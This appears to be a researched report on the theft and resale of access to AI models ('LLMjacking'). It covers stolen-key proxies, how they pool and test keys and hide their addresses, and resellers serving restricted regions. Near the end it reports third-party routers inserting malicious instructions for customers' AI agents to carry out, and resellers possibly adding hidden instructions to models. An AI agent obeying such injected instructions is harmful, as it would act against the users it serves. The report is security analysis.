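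Amazon made a business decision to stop accepting new AWS customers based in Russia or Belarus, which it announced in March 2022 without an end date. According to Silicon Republic's *AWS is no longer accepting new customers in Russia and Belarus* (2022), existing customers could stay. GeekWire reported that an Amazon spokesman had cited current events, uncertainty and a lack of credit in Russia. The policy did affect ordinary citizens, since a student in Russia without an AWS account could not open one to use Bedrock, even if sanctions law allowed it.

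Microsoft stopped all new sales in Russia the same month. *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that the company began cutting off existing corporate customers from its cloud services in May 2024. Microsoft was following the law in this case, and The Record reported that its letter to customers cited EU sanctions on supplying management and design software to organisations incorporated in Russia. The Moscow Times noted that the cut-off did not affect individual customers, which contradicts Sysdig's broad statement about ordinary citizens.

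Model makers also decide where people may use their products. OpenAI supports its API only in the countries on a published list, which doesn't include Belarus, and may suspend accounts used elsewhere. Anthropic limits its Claude website to customers who are physically in a supported region. These rules apply to students as well as companies, so they can exclude people whom sanctions law doesn't restrict. Getting around them breaks the model maker's terms but doesn't necessarily violate any sanctions.

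Later evidence of how people in Russia reach Western models is scarce. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from restricted regions were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. Its example was China, and students can't use the subsidiary route. A VPN could hide a student's location from a model maker's website, but the student would still need an account and, for paid services, an accepted payment method. A student who uses somebody else's bot avoids these checks, whether the bot's operator pays for the model or uses stolen keys.

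## What is known of the market in stolen model access

In its September 2024 report, Sysdig concluded that the search for stolen credentials was creating a black market in access to models. It had good reasons to suspect one. Users of roleplay programs such as SillyTavern need their own credentials for a model, and Sysdig said that some paid for them while others used free trials or stolen keys. SillyTavern can also connect to a reverse proxy, which lets many people share the same keys. Sysdig also listed resale among the attackers' motives and said that the buyers included people banned by a model provider and organisations in sanctioned countries.

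Sysdig's September 2024 report does not document any prices, sellers or sales. People who share a proxy may be friends, or members of a forum where someone gives access away. The black market was therefore an inference in 2024. Later evidence shows that people do sell unauthorised access to models, but it provides much less information about how many of these sellers depend on stolen keys.

### From stolen key to paying user

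Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes scripts that thieves use to sort stolen keys, many of which no longer work or can't reach a model. Some scripts checked which Claude models an AWS key could use and whether it gave access to the account's billing. Others checked the usage limits on OpenAI keys, or whether a content filter was on at Microsoft's Azure cloud. Thieves tested cloud credentials this way before selling them, so the person who steals a key needn't be the one who runs the proxy.

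The proxy's operator then adds the working keys to a pool. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on making such servers more secure, explains how the software works, whether or not its operator is honest. The operator gives each customer a separate credential for the proxy. When a prompt arrives, the proxy checks that credential, picks a provider account from the pool, attaches the account's key and forwards the prompt. It then returns the answer and records how many tokens the customer used. This lets the operator charge customers by use, cut them off, or replace a key that has stopped working without telling anyone.

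Operators also have to reach customers without exposing their servers. Sysdig found that many used a free service that creates temporary web addresses from four random words and requires no registration. They posted the addresses on a text-sharing site, sometimes scattering the four words around the page so that automated searches would miss them. The links spread through 4chan and Discord, and scams were common.

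### A proxy with a price

Sysdig found some of these proxies through its own honeypots. An attacker had asked a model to write a script for use with a proxy, and the prompts contained the proxies' addresses. These led Sysdig to more than 20 proxies, one of which sold 30 days of access for $30 through an online shop. The September report had lacked this kind of evidence.

The proxy published usage statistics that reset whenever it rebooted. After about four and a half days, they showed 132,651 prompts and 2.213 billion tokens. The proxy's software calculated the cost as $21,868, but it charged every token at the prompt price. Since tokens in answers cost more, Sysdig used the average of the two prices and got $49,596, or almost $11,000 a day.

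The true cost was probably closer to the lower figure, since an average of nearly 16,700 tokens per request suggests long chats in which the prompts contained far more text than the answers. If the answers averaged 500 tokens and cost five times as much per token as the prompts, the total would be about $24,500, or $5,350 a day.

Even so, an operator who paid for the models could hardly have made money at $30 a customer. By the software's own low estimate, a month of such use would cost about $143,000, which would take nearly 4,800 subscribers to cover. The statistics showed 18 people using the proxy at the time. The number of subscribers was no doubt higher, but unless it ran into the thousands, someone else was paying for the models. This is stronger evidence of theft than anything Sysdig published about the keys. Sysdig described many of the hundreds of keys on another proxy only as "likely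 stolen".

The loss may not have been spread evenly over the proxy's keys. The proxy had 36 keys at the time, including 32 for OpenAI and only one for AWS, yet Claude models on AWS accounted for two-thirds of the tokens and about 82% of the cost calculated by the software. The operator may have been replacing AWS keys as they stopped working, or a single AWS customer may have borne most of the loss. One ordinary account could have handled the use of Claude 3 Opus, which averaged about 131,000 tokens a minute, well within AWS's default limit of 400,000.

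Sysdig's larger estimates in the same report deserve less trust. Sysdig wrote that cloud models could cost several hundred thousand dollars a month, and supported this with figures it got by asking ChatGPT. One of these figures was almost $13 million for a month of continuous use of an IBM service.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft has sued a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Sysdig's February 2025 summary of the complaint, Microsoft accused the defendants of stealing credentials, using them to abuse its generative AI services, and making abusive images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The complaint alone doesn't establish how the defendants operated.

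### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In January 2026, the AI security company Pillar Security described a marketplace that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the usual price. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported that the marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. They traced it to a person using the alias "Hecker", partly because the name appeared on the site's administration page.

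Pillar set up honeypots that looked like unprotected AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners found the servers. Usually two to eight hours later, computers that Pillar linked to the marketplace tested which models each server offered and how well they answered. Sysdig described the same order of events, but with stolen keys instead of open servers.

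The 35,000 sessions don't measure the marketplace's activity. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign, whose operators were looking for servers that connect models to a company's files and databases. Pillar believed they wanted a way into the companies' networks. The remaining sessions show people looking for servers and testing them, but don't show anyone selling access. Cohen and Fogel's overview doesn't describe a test purchase or a customer's prompt arriving at a honeypot.

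Pillar's honeypots imitated systems that anyone could use without a password, such as Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines. An Ollama server can't supply Claude, so a marketplace that sells Claude needs another source, such as a company's unprotected chatbot or a stolen key.

Sysdig nevertheless treated Pillar's findings as confirmation. In *LLMjacking: From Emerging Threat to Black Market Reality*, Morin (2026) wrote for the company that researchers had predicted a market in 2024 and that new investigations had confirmed it. Her main evidence was Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which does support the existence of a market in unauthorised access. Morin's definition of LLMjacking covers this market because it includes exposed servers. But the September 2024 report made a narrower claim, about stolen cloud credentials, and presented the black market as a fact, not a prediction.

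### Incident reports from 2026

Companies that investigate break-ins have better evidence about stolen keys because they can examine a victim's account. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) summarises a May 2026 case from the annual threat report of CrowdStrike, one of the largest of these companies. The intruder had a long-term access key that couldn't use the models at first, so they gained wider permissions and enabled model access through the provider's website. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the provider's limits slowed them. That is about 300 times the rate of the burst Sysdig recorded in July 2024. CrowdStrike did not give the final bill.

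CrowdStrike thought that many of these requests came from the intruder's customers. The requests went to several models in several regions, and the prompts and answers varied in length. The intruder also sent small requests at intervals to check that the service was still working. These checks probably mean that the intruder had users who depended on the service. The variety is weaker evidence, because a thief with one large job could produce some of it.

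Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has linked stolen credentials to particular resellers. In some of its 2026 cases, requests made with the stolen credentials came from servers running new-api, an open-source proxy program. One server involved in an attack also hosted a shop listing models and their prices. Some thieves were using an exposed credential in a reseller's pool within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them.

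Google published the most detailed account, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), on 2 November 2026. It draws on several cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google saw a division of labour between the criminals who break into accounts and the operators of what Google calls "LLM Mixers", proxies that pool stolen access and resell it. Google expects criminals to favour this trade over cryptocurrency mining.

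One of the mixers, Jet Night, sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) puts the usual price of a legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250. Google attributed nearly $1 million of one victim's model costs to Jet Night. *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. This is uncertain because a bill can show that the service used one victim's account, but not where the rest of its access came from.

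Google also reported more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. The victim's bill of nearly $1 million probably grew over a longer period. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, puts the two figures together in its headline, which makes it look as if the victim lost the money in eight hours. That would mean an average of almost $2 a request, about 40 times what Permiso paid in 2024. Long sessions with an AI coding agent can cost far more than a roleplay chat, but Google described the worst daily losses as "exceeding $100,000", and it would probably have said so if a customer had lost ten times that in eight hours.

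In several cases, intruders switched on Bedrock or Google's Gemini API themselves, and the victims were billed for AI services they had never used. Sysdig had seen thieves try to do this in 2024. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) described an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts inside a victim's cloud to get around controls, and who watched the provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

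Google found victims in finance, retail, technology and transport, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). As Duggan pointed out, Google didn't give the number of victims or incidents or the total loss, so its figures describe only the large cases it chose to publish. The loss of nearly $1 million that Unit 42 reported may be one of those cases, since neither company named the victim. Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against these thefts. Still, three companies with access to victims' accounts have separately found signs of resale, which is much better evidence than Sysdig had in 2024.

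### Resellers where models are restricted

Resellers have a large potential market in countries where the model makers don't offer their services. The Russian student in Sysdig's logs may have been using a reseller. Most of what researchers have since learned is about resellers, often called transfer stations, that serve users in China. Unit 42 found many of their advertisements on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao, including one that offered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9, or about $5. Many of the customers are developers looking for cheap access, a different group from the roleplayers who filled the logs in 2024.

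Some of the customers are academics. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for resellers' addresses in the code that researchers publish with their papers. Of 92 projects from two leading conferences that used language models through an API, 21 relied on at least one reseller. The team then traced those addresses to other projects and found 17 resellers used in 187 papers, most of them by authors at institutions in places such as China. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed before the team finished writing.

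Nobody has measured how much of this trade depends on stolen keys. Unit 42 wrote that "many operators turn to stolen credentials", reasoning that a reseller can't buy tokens at full price and profit by selling them for less. Resellers do need cheap tokens, but theft is only one way to get them. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check where resellers' access came from, because resellers don't disclose it. Eleven of the 17 services ran on the open-source program one-api or its offshoots, including new-api. Permiso saw thieves using one-api in 2024, but legitimate companies can use the same software to manage keys they pay for.

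Resellers also use the free access that model makers offer through chat websites, trials and promotional credits. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn such access into an API that other programs can use. Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. About a fifth of the routes to a model that the researchers traced could switch between accounts, so an operator with many free accounts could combine their allowances. The study also cites a reseller called Poison Claude, which pooled promotional credits from AWS. Reselling free access usually breaks the provider's terms, but it doesn't leave another customer with a bill.

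Hou and colleagues counted software rather than sales, so their study can't show what share of resold access comes from free accounts. It does weaken the argument that a low price proves theft, because a seller with enough promotional credits could offer Claude at half price without stealing anything. The discounts in Operation Bizarre Bazaar therefore don't by themselves show that the access was stolen. Free credits are a less likely explanation for the $30 proxy, because its operator would have needed at least $4,800 in new credits every day.

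### What buyers receive

A reseller can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model failed. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4, a small open model from China. In a trial on servers whose models the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of those running the advertised model, so false alarms can't explain most of the failures.

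All three services passed the check, which suggested that they supplied the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 84% through Google to about 37% through the resellers. The researchers couldn't tell why, but a reseller might have changed the model's settings or added hidden instructions.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *What the Middleman Delivers*, buying access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers. The answers differed measurably from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The study covered only English-language sites that took cards or PayPal, so its results may not apply to the transfer stations on Taobao. It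 also didn't examine whether any resellers used stolen keys.

Some buyers may pay for tokens they never used. Five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more prompt tokens than the official service counted for the same request. The researchers could confirm from their account balance that one of the five had charged them for the extra tokens.

If a reseller answers a request for GPT-5 with a small open model, it uses no stolen OpenAI key for that request, and the buyer is the one who loses money. The same service may still use stolen keys for other requests, so its prices and customer numbers don't show how much its operator has stolen.

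The proxy's operator can also see everything buyers send through it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 such services by Liu and colleagues. Nine inserted malicious instructions for the customer's software to carry out, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Developers who use a cheap reseller for coding may therefore have their own keys stolen.
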